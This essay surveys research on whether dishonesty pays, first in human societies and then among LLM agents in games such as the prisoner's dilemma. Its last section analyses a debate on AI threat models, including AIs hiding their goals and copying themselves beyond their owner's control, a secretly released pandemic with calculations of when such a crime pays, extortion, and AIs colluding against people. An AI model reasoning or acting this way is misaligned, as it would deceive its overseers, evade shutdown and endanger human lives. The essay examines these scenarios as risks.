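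Reproductive success depends on children's health and survival as well as their number. Parents with high psychopathy scores tended to invest less in their children, and impulsive and antisocial traits went with more illness and death among both parents and offspring. A neglectful father may still leave many healthy descendants if the mother or her relatives make up for him. How a man treats his own relatives also matters, because they carry many of the same genes. In a study of 289 violent men, those with higher psychopathy scores had attacked people less closely related to them. Many other studies have measured only sexual behaviour or attitudes to parenting, which are poor substitutes for a count of descendants, since a man with many partners may not have many children.

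In *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, Međedović and Hromatko (2025) analysed survey answers from 690 Croatians aged 21 to 66. Psychopathy had almost no simple correlation with number of children (−0.01). It predicted more children only after they controlled for sadism, two other personality traits, age, education, income and other circumstances. With those controls, their estimates imply that a person one standard deviation higher in psychopathy had about 11% more children, while a person one standard deviation higher in sadism had about 11% fewer.

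The adjusted figure applies to a callous person who is no more sadistic than average. But callous people tend to be more sadistic (the two traits had a correlation of 0.55), so in practice much of the apparent advantage disappears. Differences in age may also contribute to the change. Međedović and Hromatko take their findings to mean that natural selection may favour psychopathy in this population, but they acknowledge that the evidence about sadism is stronger.

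They also tested whether these traits are more useful in cities, where a cheat might more easily meet people who do not know him. The size of the town made no significant difference. Ene and colleagues predict, however, that psychopathic traits would reduce the number of descendants among hunter-gatherers, who depend on each other for food and childcare and ostracise people who do not cooperate. Among the BaYaka of the Congo, for example, people with larger social networks are better nourished and have more children. Ene and colleagues found no study that had measured psychopathy among hunter-gatherers. None of this research tests Mealey's prediction that exploitative people do better where they are rare.

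### Does honesty pay more in a trusting country?

Data on societies can only compare those with more honesty to those with less, because no real society consists entirely of psychopaths or entirely of honest people. Slemrod and Katuscak (2005), in *Do Trust and Trustworthiness Pay Off?*, came closest to asking how the rewards of honesty differ between more and less honest societies. They began with a model of business between strangers.

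In the model, an investor decides whether to entrust 1 unit to a partner. If the partner is honest, each of them gains *a*. If he steals the money, he gains 1 and the investor loses 1. An honest pair stays together for the next round with probability α, but a theft ends the partnership. Someone without an investor finds a new one with probability β, and new investors trust him with probability *p*. Nobody knows how anyone has behaved in the past. In the 2002 version of the paper, Slemrod and Katuscak show that the partner's average earnings per round are

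βpa/(1 − α + αβp) if he is honest, and βp if he steals.

Honesty therefore earns more when a is greater than 1 − α + αβp.

Suppose a is 0.4, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. If a quarter of new investors are trusting, an honest partner earns about 0.17 a round and a thief about 0.13. If three quarters are trusting, the honest partner earns 0.30 and the thief about 0.38. Both are better off in the more trusting society, but the thief gains more because he loses his investor each time he steals and can more easily find another who will trust him.

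In survey data, by contrast, people who condemned lying had lower household incomes on average, while people who trusted others had higher ones. Slemrod and Katuscak found this using interviews from 18 countries in the early 1990s. Interviewers asked whether most people can be trusted and whether lying in one's own interest can ever be justified. Slemrod and Katuscak treated people who condemned lying as trustworthy, and allowed for education, age and sex when comparing incomes. The link between income and condemning lying was negative in countries where few people trusted others and positive where many did.

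A later model by the same economists, in *Trust and Trustworthiness in an Economy with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Katuščák and Slemrod, 2006), suggests how this could happen. In the model, more trust generally makes people less trustworthy when nobody can observe their past conduct, but more trustworthy when others can observe it well. The 2005 survey result would make sense if trusting countries are also places where others know a cheat's past conduct. The countries may differ in other ways too, such as how long business relationships last, so the result does not contradict the first model. Slemrod and Katuščák also conclude that countries with little trust may be in a trap, where most people have no reason to become more trusting or more trustworthy, although everyone would benefit if enough of them did.

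There is reason to doubt that the survey measured honesty well enough to show where honesty pays. Only 7% of Brazilians said that most people can be trusted, compared with 52% of Canadians, yet the two countries had almost identical average scores for condemning lying (8.20 and 8.18 out of 10). In an experiment with real money by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, people's answers about their own trustworthiness did not predict whether they acted trustworthily. Practised liars also have good reason to say that lying is never justified. Slemrod and Katuscak reply that the answers must partly reflect behaviour because they are systematically related to incomes. But religion or social class could influence both a family's income and what its members say about lying.

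Their results also seem to conflict with those of Strimling and colleagues, who found that unselfish people earn more, but the two studies measured different things. For example, a businessman may give generously to charity and still think a lie is sometimes justified in a negotiation.

### How much trust is best?

Trusting others is different from being honest, but both affect how much a person gains from dealing with strangers. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, the economists Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso examined a European survey in which people rated their trust in others from 0 to 10. Incomes rose with trust up to a point and then fell. They suggest that very trusting people get cheated too often, while very suspicious people miss profitable opportunities. The income lost by trusting far too much or far too little was comparable to the income lost by not going to college.

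On this account, the best amount of trust depends on how reliable other people are, as it did for the painter who could choose to work alone.

De Bliek, in *Does Trust Pay Off?*, divided people into a low-trust and a high-trust class and found, using two waves of wage data, that the high-trust class earned more. Wages could still be highest at a middle level of trust, because an analysis with only two classes could not detect such a peak.

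### Honesty where others break the rules

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz measured dishonesty without asking people to admit to it. They had 2,568 young people in 23 countries each roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. Reporting 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and reporting 6 earned nothing. Nobody could check an individual's report, but average earnings would be 2.5 units if everyone was honest and 5 if everyone claimed the maximum.

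People claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. But average claims were well below 5 everywhere, so many people in every country did not behave like the theorist's opportunist, who would always have claimed 5 because lying was safe. Many participants seem to have bent the rule by reporting the better of their two rolls. If everyone did this, the average claim would be about 3.5.

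Gächter and Schulz used figures on rule-breaking from 2003, when their participants were too young to have contributed to it. It is therefore plausible that growing up among rule-breakers weakens honesty, though parents might also have passed on the attitudes that made rule-breaking common. The experiment does not show whether the more dishonest participants did better in life, but it is relevant to whether norms survive, because widespread cheating may make the next generation more willing to cheat.

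### Harsh conditions and exploitative personalities

A much larger study found a similar pattern in personality. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*, used questionnaires from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries and 144,000 in the 50 American states. These measured the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to justify doing so. The researchers compared each place's average score with its levels of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier.

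Scores were higher where conditions had been worse. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* lists Indonesia, Mexico, Louisiana and Nevada as examples of places with high scores, and Denmark, New Zealand, Utah and Vermont as examples of places with low scores. The university calls the relation moderate, but in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*, Ingo Zettler calls the correlation small. He argues that people who see others break rules without consequences learn to think of themselves first. Mealey similarly expected the number of secondary sociopaths to vary with social conditions.

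The study does not establish that harsh conditions make people exploitative. The 20-year gap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because corrupt or poor countries often stay that way for generations. Exploitative people could have caused the corruption, or something else, such as weak courts, could encourage both corruption and exploitative behavior.

Another problem is that people took the questionnaires online, and those who did so in poor countries may differ more from their neighbours than those in rich countries do. Average scores were also below the middle of the scale in every country. Careless answers tend to fall around the middle, so a country where more people answered carelessly would look more exploitative than it was. The study also did not measure how well individuals were doing, so it cannot show whether exploitative people in Nevada or Indonesia were better off than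 their honest neighbours.

### Rich countries differ in more than honesty

Trusting societies tend to be richer. Slemrod and Katuscak describe a study of 29 countries by Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer, in which economies grew faster where more people trusted each other. Trust was more closely related to a country's income in later years than in earlier ones, which suggests that trust contributes to growth, though prosperity could also make people more trusting. Other researchers found that trusting countries have more efficient courts and less corruption. Good courts may make it safer to trust people, so it is hard to tell how much of a country's wealth comes from its citizens' honesty and how much from its institutions.

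These differences between countries can easily hide how honesty affects an individual's income. In the data that Slemrod and Katuscak used, average household income was about $36,000 in Canada and $6,400 in Brazil. A dishonest Canadian would probably earn more than an honest Brazilian, but mainly because wages are higher in Canada. Finding out whether dishonesty raised his income would require comparing him with honest Canadians of similar age and education.

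## How AI agents behave in repeated social dilemmas

Researchers can use AI agents to create societies made up entirely of honest players or entirely of cheats, unlike any real country. The agents in these experiments are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Researchers describe a game in a written instruction, called a prompt, and ask the model for a move. After each round, they add both players' moves and scores to the prompt and ask again. They can place the same model among cooperators, cheats or any mixture of the two and compare its scores.

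### GPT-4 over ten rounds

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,224 ten-round games between older models (GPT-4, two of its predecessors, Claude 2 and Llama 2). In games of the prisoner's dilemma type, GPT-4 did best, earning 87% of what it would have received if both players had always played in its favour, compared with 73% for Llama 2.

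GPT-4 did well mainly because it rarely cooperated again after its partner defected. In a dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 for T, R, P and S, it cooperated until its partner defected and then defected in every remaining round. It did this even against a simple program that defected only in the first of ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 90 points in that game and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated again from the second round, it would have earned 72 and the program 82.

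The extra 18 points depended on a partner that never retaliated. If the partner had responded to the first defection with tit-for-tat, both would have ended up defecting for 5 points a round instead of cooperating for 8. But everyone knew the number of rounds, so by backward induction constant defection was still the equilibrium.

Small changes to the prompt greatly changed GPT-4's behavior. When the researchers mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection. When they told it that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected from the first round.

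The same stubbornness lowered GPT-4's own score in a game where two players each choose one of two options. If they choose the same option, one player gets 10 points and the other gets 7, and which player gets 10 depends on the option. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 always chose the one that could give it 10 points and scored 50 over ten rounds. It would have scored 85 by matching the program's moves. GPT-4 could predict those moves when asked, but it began to alternate only when the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice.

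Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the prisoner's dilemma, the step slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no detectable difference to people's scores.

### When the game is likely to end soon

GPT-4 did not change its behaviour when the researchers varied the chance of another round, whereas people usually cooperate more when that chance is high. Later models differ from each other in this respect. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in one case, Anthropic competed with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments began with two copies each of twelve strategies, and those that scored higher per move gained copies over five phases.

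The chance that a match ended after each round was 10, 25 or 75%, so w, the chance of another round, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can deter selfish players only when w is at least two thirds, so cooperation should be worthwhile only at the two higher values. The table shows how two models played and how many copies of each remained from the original two.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Copies at the end | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Copies at the end |
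|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 3 | 85% | 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 2 | 77% | 2 |
| 75% | 96% | 0 | 2% | 16 |

When matches were short, Google's model almost always defected and took over two thirds of the population. The other eight places went to suspicious tit-for-tat, a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner's previous move. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and died out after two phases.

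Nearly every move among the winners was a defection, so they earned little more than 1 point per move. Over the whole tournament, Google's model averaged 2.21 points per move and OpenAI's 2.17. The averages are probably so close because Google's includes the later phases, when there were few players left to exploit.

These tournaments are less decisive than they look in the table, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each one only once. In the 25% tournament shown here, no strategy gained or lost a copy, which they interpret as a balance between cooperation and exploitation. Rounding may explain some of this stability, because a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third.

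In the final tournament, three language models played against each other, a program that calculates its opponent's likely strategy, and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of moves. Each model started with four copies; Google's rose to six and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to five, while OpenAI's fell to three. Claude was the quickest to resume cooperation after a defection, so a forgiving agent could do well against these opponents.

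### Do agents that reason more defect more?

Some newer models, called reasoning models, work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether this makes them more selfish. The researchers used several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a *public goods game*, in which four players each decide whether to contribute to a common project. The contributions are doubled and divided equally among the players, so a player gets back only half of each point he gives.

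The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single games.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but two results weaken the case that reasoning by itself causes defection. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 with reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 are also different models, which may differ in many ways besides reasoning. Claude offers a cleaner comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and its cooperation rate differed little between the two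 settings.

Li and Shirado did find a large effect within GPT-4o. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when they had it divide the decision into 15 steps. But the model generated those steps itself, and they were not always neutral. In one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Cooperation could have fallen because of steps like this one rather than because of careful thought in general.

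Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer public goods game in which agents could also punish. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything, and 40 if none contributed anything.

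| Model | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

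The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but they did not all behave like opportunists. At medium effort, o3-mini never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas o1-mini did so 69% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 contributed generously here, although it cooperated in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 single-round public goods games.

As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose, it contributed more but earned less. The rise in contributions is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself leads to free-riding. Contributing 12.6 tokens would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens if nobody had used sanctions, 10.5 more than they actually earned. Punishment probably accounts for most of this loss, since each punishment token destroys four tokens in all, and o3-mini used punishments more, relative to rewards, as its effort rose. The researchers ran the highest setting only once, so the trend is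 uncertain. Still, it shows that contributing more does not necessarily make a society richer if its members spend the gains on punishing each other. The models without reasoning mostly gave rewards, unlike the people in the experiment on which this game was based.

A comparison of newer models makes reasoning look even less important. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four social dilemmas. In single games, all the newer models defected nearly always, including a version of Gemini that had to answer without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, so the models that defected were following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had left the agents' goals open.

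### What cheats and cooperators earn in the same group

To see who gains from cooperation, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. They tested every possible mix of the two models 100 times. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups earned less as the number of o1 agents rose. After ten rounds, agents in all-GPT-4o groups had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 in all-o1 groups.

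Each model also changed the other's behaviour. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, especially when it had more o1 partners, while o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. An o1 agent could gain from a GPT-4o partner's cooperation, but it gradually reduced that cooperation.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the painters' payoffs. When some of them were persistent defectors, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash earned an average of 1.54 points per move, over 30% less than without such defectors. The gap lasted through all five rounds. The average includes the defectors' own earnings, so it shows the society's loss but not whether the defectors benefited.

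Scores from groups in which everyone cooperates are just as easy to misread. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 points, more than the four other models and well above the human average of 212. It earned that score only because its partner also cooperated in every round.

The model behind the agents can also affect which type spreads. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Willis and colleagues gave agents aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and analysed which would succeed in an evolving population. The results favoured aggressive agents more with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

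### Cooperation over ten generations

In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether AI agents could develop a cooperative norm and pass it on. They used a *donor game*, in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. But the donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, and how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved before that.

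Each generation had twelve agents running on the same model. After twelve rounds, the six richest survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per model.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a clear improvement, and only in three of its five runs. The successful runs began with average donations of 50, 53 and 54%, and the unsuccessful ones with 44 and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold below which a society ends up in mutual defection, like the tipping points in the evolutionary models. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if initial donations made no difference, the three runs with the highest initial donations would have a one-in-ten chance of being the three that succeeded.

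By the tenth generation, one Claude agent's strategy was to start by donating 62% of its resources and give less to anyone who had been stingy, while one GPT-4o agent's was to start at 6%. In the best GPT-4o run, the survivors were rarely the more generous agents, so newcomers had little generosity to learn from.

In another version of the game, an agent could also punish another by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the other's. Claude's societies became somewhat richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash's agents punished in 14% of encounters, and their societies became much poorer. Each society ran on a single model, so the experiment could not show whether Claude's generous agents would have prospered among less generous ones.

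### Selfish instructions under different rules

CoopEval provides some of that missing evidence, because Tewolde and colleagues matched every model with every other. They also prompted each agent to maximise its own points, so the agents resemble the opportunist described in theory, at least in the goal they were given.

Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the single games. Agents could play the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, or meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent moves. They could also hand their decision to a *mediator*, a program with a publicly known plan, such as cooperating if both players use it and defecting otherwise. Under the last rule, agents could agree on contracts that required payments for particular moves. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

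The table shows each model's average earnings across the four dilemmas, scaled so that an agent scores 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Model | Single game | Same partner | New partners with records | Mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
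| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| All models | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the single games, GPT-4o earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, because it cooperated with agents that did not. But agents with the same selfish instructions recovered more than half of the gains from cooperation when they kept the same partner, and 80% when they could make contracts. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperation by their own payoffs. Both versions of Gemini earned more than 1 under contracts, which was possible only because others received less. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

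Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. In single games, the more cooperative agents disappeared and average earnings fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, the same switching led to nearly full cooperation and raised average earnings to 0.99 or more. The researchers repeated each combination of agents only three times, so small differences between individual models mean little.

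Reputation did much worse than repeated play, although in theory both can support full cooperation. Agents usually defected on partners who had just defected, as a reciprocator would. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so agents gained little from a good record. When agents could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, the average fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Claude's societies in the donor game had done better with this kind of extra information, so the value of the information seems to depend on the model or the game.

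### Known games, written instructions and harmless losses

The models had probably read about many of these games during training. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not have relied on memory alone, since they faced unfamiliar opponents and matches of uncertain length. But the rule that a short future favours defection is in the published literature, and a model could apply it without having seen the tournament. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and that most did worse in less familiar games. They suggest that the models may have encountered the prisoner's dilemma more often in training.

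Prompts also affect the results. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes a prisoner's dilemma played once and framed as sharing between friends. GPT-4 cooperated and explained that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship, although in theory the lack of a later round is a reason to defect. Experiments that use prompts about friendship or maximising points may therefore measure the instructions more than any lasting disposition of the model.

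The agents also have nothing at stake but points. An agent that loses them does not go hungry, lose its home or face an angry neighbour, and a strategy "dies out" when the researcher stops running copies of it. The prompt can make points the goal, but these games cannot show what an agent would do if a single betrayal would bring it something of lasting use. As in most of the experiments with people, the players could not refuse a partner, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let their agents change groups.

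## Would capable AI agents keep to social norms?

An AI agent that owned money, signed contracts and planned years ahead would have much more at stake than points in a game. Predicting what it would do involves two questions that writers on AI often treat as one. The first is whether capable agents will be opportunists at all, and the second is how opportunists would behave if they ran much of the economy. In December 2024 two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Steven Byrnes, argued at length, mostly about the second question.

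### Lawful paperclips

Barnett (2024) predicted in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AI agents with their own goals will appear before any of them is strong enough to take over the world. If people can shut down or alter an agent as soon as it admits to an unwelcome goal, it has good reason to hide the goal, and perhaps to copy itself onto computers its owner does not control. Barnett would give such agents some legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly.

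Barnett's example is an AI that is about as capable as a person and wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Stealing might let it make more for a while, but it would risk being deactivated and making none. If the law lets it earn and spend money, it does better to trade honestly and buy its paperclips. Barnett accepts that this reasoning fails for an agent that wants to steal for its own sake, but he thinks few agents would want that.

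Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the brain, replied in the comments that this is like ending burglary by giving burglars the money. However much the law allows, an agent that wants something it forbids will look for ways to get it. In Byrnes's version of the example, the AI can make some paperclips without property rights, more with them, and more still if it can also start a pandemic from a secret laboratory, since AIs don't get sick and some would profit from the upheaval.

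Barnett answered that antisocial plans usually fail because societies have developed ways to discourage and punish them. When cheating does work, others copy it, and deception becomes normal until institutions respond. He gave the example of students using ChatGPT to do their schoolwork, which spread because it worked. Schools may respond by having students work under supervision.

The first half of this account matches the evolutionary models, but the second half depends on someone being willing to respond. In a school full of opportunists, for example, some of the supervisors would sell the answers instead of stopping the cheating.

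### People who never consider theft

Byrnes thinks most people are honest for a different reason. The idea of stealing never occurs to them, so they never weigh whether it would pay. They care a lot about how they look to the people they respect, although to them this feels like doing what is right. He thinks this drive is innate. If he is right, law-abiding people may know of few profitable crimes even if many exist, because hardly any of them have spent months looking.

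He also cites as evidence an acquaintance he considers a sociopath, who took too much credit for a joint project and became head of research at a major university. One memorable success is weak evidence of how callous people fare on average. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people gained no detectable advantage in power at work.

Barnett believes that biology gives people simpler preferences, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10, and that social behaviour comes mostly from culture. In his view, people adopted property rights and contracts because these helped them cooperate, and only later came to care about respecting them. He expects rational AI agents with similar problems to acquire similar motives. Byrnes replied that culture and instinct are compatible explanations here, because he thinks people have an innate motivation to follow whatever norms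 their culture has.

The die-rolling experiment by Gächter and Schulz gives each of them some support, since many people held back from lying even when it was safe, though they held back less where rule-breaking was common. Neither result shows that a machine would come to care about rules it found useful, rather than drop them when they were no longer useful.

This is why Byrnes warns against carrying intuitions from a society with about 1% sociopaths into one with 99%. In the first, nearly everyone thinks the norms are right and will shame or punish violators, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. In the second, the police, judges, soldiers and tax officials are sociopaths too, so Byrnes would drop the word "norms" and talk only about rules that somebody enforces by hard power. Those rules must also be enforced against the enforcers and against large coalitions that would gain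 by replacing them. Kant posed much the same problem with his nation of devils. Byrnes does not call enforcing such rules impossible, and he notes that cryptocurrency developers already treat everyone as a potential thief. But he expects it to be harder in the physical world, where people have vulnerable bodies and cannot see everything.

Another commenter, aogara, pointed out that companies and states mostly pursue their own interests, yet institutions keep much of their conduct within bounds. Byrnes found this only mildly reassuring. Companies lobby for weaker regulation, capture their regulators and have hidden the dangers of their products, and states still go to war. The people who run companies and states also need breathable air, which an AI does not. Copies of an AI could also share one goal and multiply far faster than a company can hire staff.

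### A secret crime with a 40% chance of capture

Byrnes gave an example that can be used to calculate when a crime is profitable. An AI has a contract with people who manage their side of it badly, and it could expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died. It can secretly start a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught, and Byrnes says that it would do so.

He does not say what happens to an AI that gets caught. If it loses everything, the crime gives it a 60% chance of doubling its wealth and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. Its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so an agent that cares only about expected wealth will commit the crime. On average, it would break even at a 50% chance of capture and lose money above that.

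The threshold moves when the penalty changes. Suppose that capture leaves the agent with a share k of its original wealth. The crime then pays when the chance of capture is below

1/(2 − k).

If the fine is half the agent's wealth, k is one half, and the crime is worthwhile unless the chance of capture exceeds 67%. A mild penalty therefore has to be much more certain than a severe one to have the same effect.

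Future trade has the opposite effect. If an honest agent expects future trade worth V times its present wealth, and would lose both the trade and its wealth if caught, the crime pays only when the chance of capture is below 1/(2 + V). At Byrnes's 40%, trade worth half the agent's present wealth makes it indifferent between committing the crime and staying honest. But this assumes that a successful crime leaves future trade unchanged. If getting rid of incompetent managers also doubled the agent's future income, the threshold would return to 50%.

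Risk aversion can also keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent values wealth by its square root, so that doubling its wealth makes it only 1.41 times as well off. At a 40% chance of capture, the crime is worth 0.6 × 1.41, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for staying honest, so the agent refuses.

| The agent's situation | The crime pays if the chance of capture is below |
|---|---|
| Capture takes everything | 50% |
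| Capture takes half its wealth | 67% |
| Capture takes everything, including future trade worth as much as its present wealth | 33% |
| Capture takes everything, and the agent values wealth by its square root | 29% |
| Capture takes everything, but an honest agent would keep only a tenth of its wealth | 95% |

In the last row, the agent expects its owner to confiscate most of what it has even if it behaves. It has little to lose, so almost no penalty will deter it. This is Barnett's best argument for giving agents secure property.

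Risk aversion may protect people less from AIs than from one another. A person has only one life to risk, but a thousand copies of an AI that share the goal of making paperclips could each take a separate gamble. About 600 would succeed, and together the copies would end up with close to 1.2 times their original wealth. The group would therefore have little reason to be cautious, unless the capture of one copy exposed the others.

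Repeating the gamble changes which agents an observer sees. If 1,000 agents each staked everything on it five times, about 922 would be ruined. The other 78 would each have 32 times their starting wealth, and together they would own about two and a half times as much as all 1,000 did at the start. Although nearly every cheat would have failed, the survivors would be the richest agents around, and others would copy them.

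The calculation also leaves out the victims. A court may be able to return stolen money once the thief is caught, but it cannot bring back people killed in a deliberately released pandemic. Rules against crimes of this kind have to prevent them, and deterring most agents is not enough because, as Byrnes says, even a tiny fraction of AIs would be sufficient to cause such a disaster.

Barnett thinks AIs would not start a pandemic in the near future, because it would cause a recession and the survivors would still control most of the physical world and would retaliate. This is a good reply as long as people have that control and can find out who was responsible.

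### When the settlement is extortion

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning it all in a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30, so both do better with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Fearon concluded that rational states go to war when bargaining fails, for example because each side bluffs about its strength or because neither trusts the other to keep to the settlement later.

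Barnett cites Fearon to show that differing values do not by themselves lead to conflict, since rational agents with different goals can still find a deal. Byrnes replies that the deal in his example would be extortion. The AI would offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, and they would gladly pay. But an AI that can profit from a secret crime cannot necessarily profit from announcing it, because people would then know whom to arrest. And if people did pay, the same AI or another one could soon return with a much larger demand.

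The terms of a settlement also get worse for people as AIs get stronger. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning control of everything people own, again worth 100, and that fighting would cost the AI 1 and people 5. The AI expects 94 from fighting, and people expect 0. A settlement is still better for both sides, but it leaves people with at most 6. Byrnes describes an extreme case in which AIs offer people a painless death if they do not resist, and in Fearon's terms even that is better for both sides than war.

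Fearon's own theory gives another reason for concern. Barnett is right that Fearon traces war to bargaining failures, but rapidly changing power is a leading cause of such failures. A growing power cannot easily promise to be satisfied with today's division once it is strong enough to demand more, so its rival may prefer to fight early. Similarly, people who expected an AI to become much stronger would have a reason to shut it down while they could, and the AI would have a reason to hide its strength or act first.

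In a brief reply, Barnett doubted that extortion would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth that people could still retire comfortably. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. A richer economy makes a generous settlement cheaper for the AIs, but it does not raise the minimum they could get people to accept.

### An agreement among AIs

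The threat in most of these examples is a single criminal, whom other AIs might help to catch. Byrnes is more worried about all the AIs acting together. If AIs do not care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to kill people and take their property, and he expects very competent agents to be able to coordinate on this.

An invented example shows why cooperation among AIs would not automatically protect people. Suppose each AI earns 10 points a round by trading with other AIs and 0.1 by trading with people, and could gain 5 points once by robbing people. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, expected future income is nine times one round's income. If only people stop trading with a robber, it loses 0.9 points of future income and still gains overall. If the other AIs stop trading with it too, it loses another 90 points, so it would not rob anyone. But if all the AIs rob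 people together, which perfect cooperation among them would make easier to organise, each gains 5 points, loses 0.9 and keeps trading with the other AIs.

In this example, the weak are protected because the strong treat an attack on the weak as a breach of the agreement among the strong. The strong would need a reason to do so, and the folk theorem does not supply one. People who could neither retaliate nor withhold anything valuable would be guaranteed very little.

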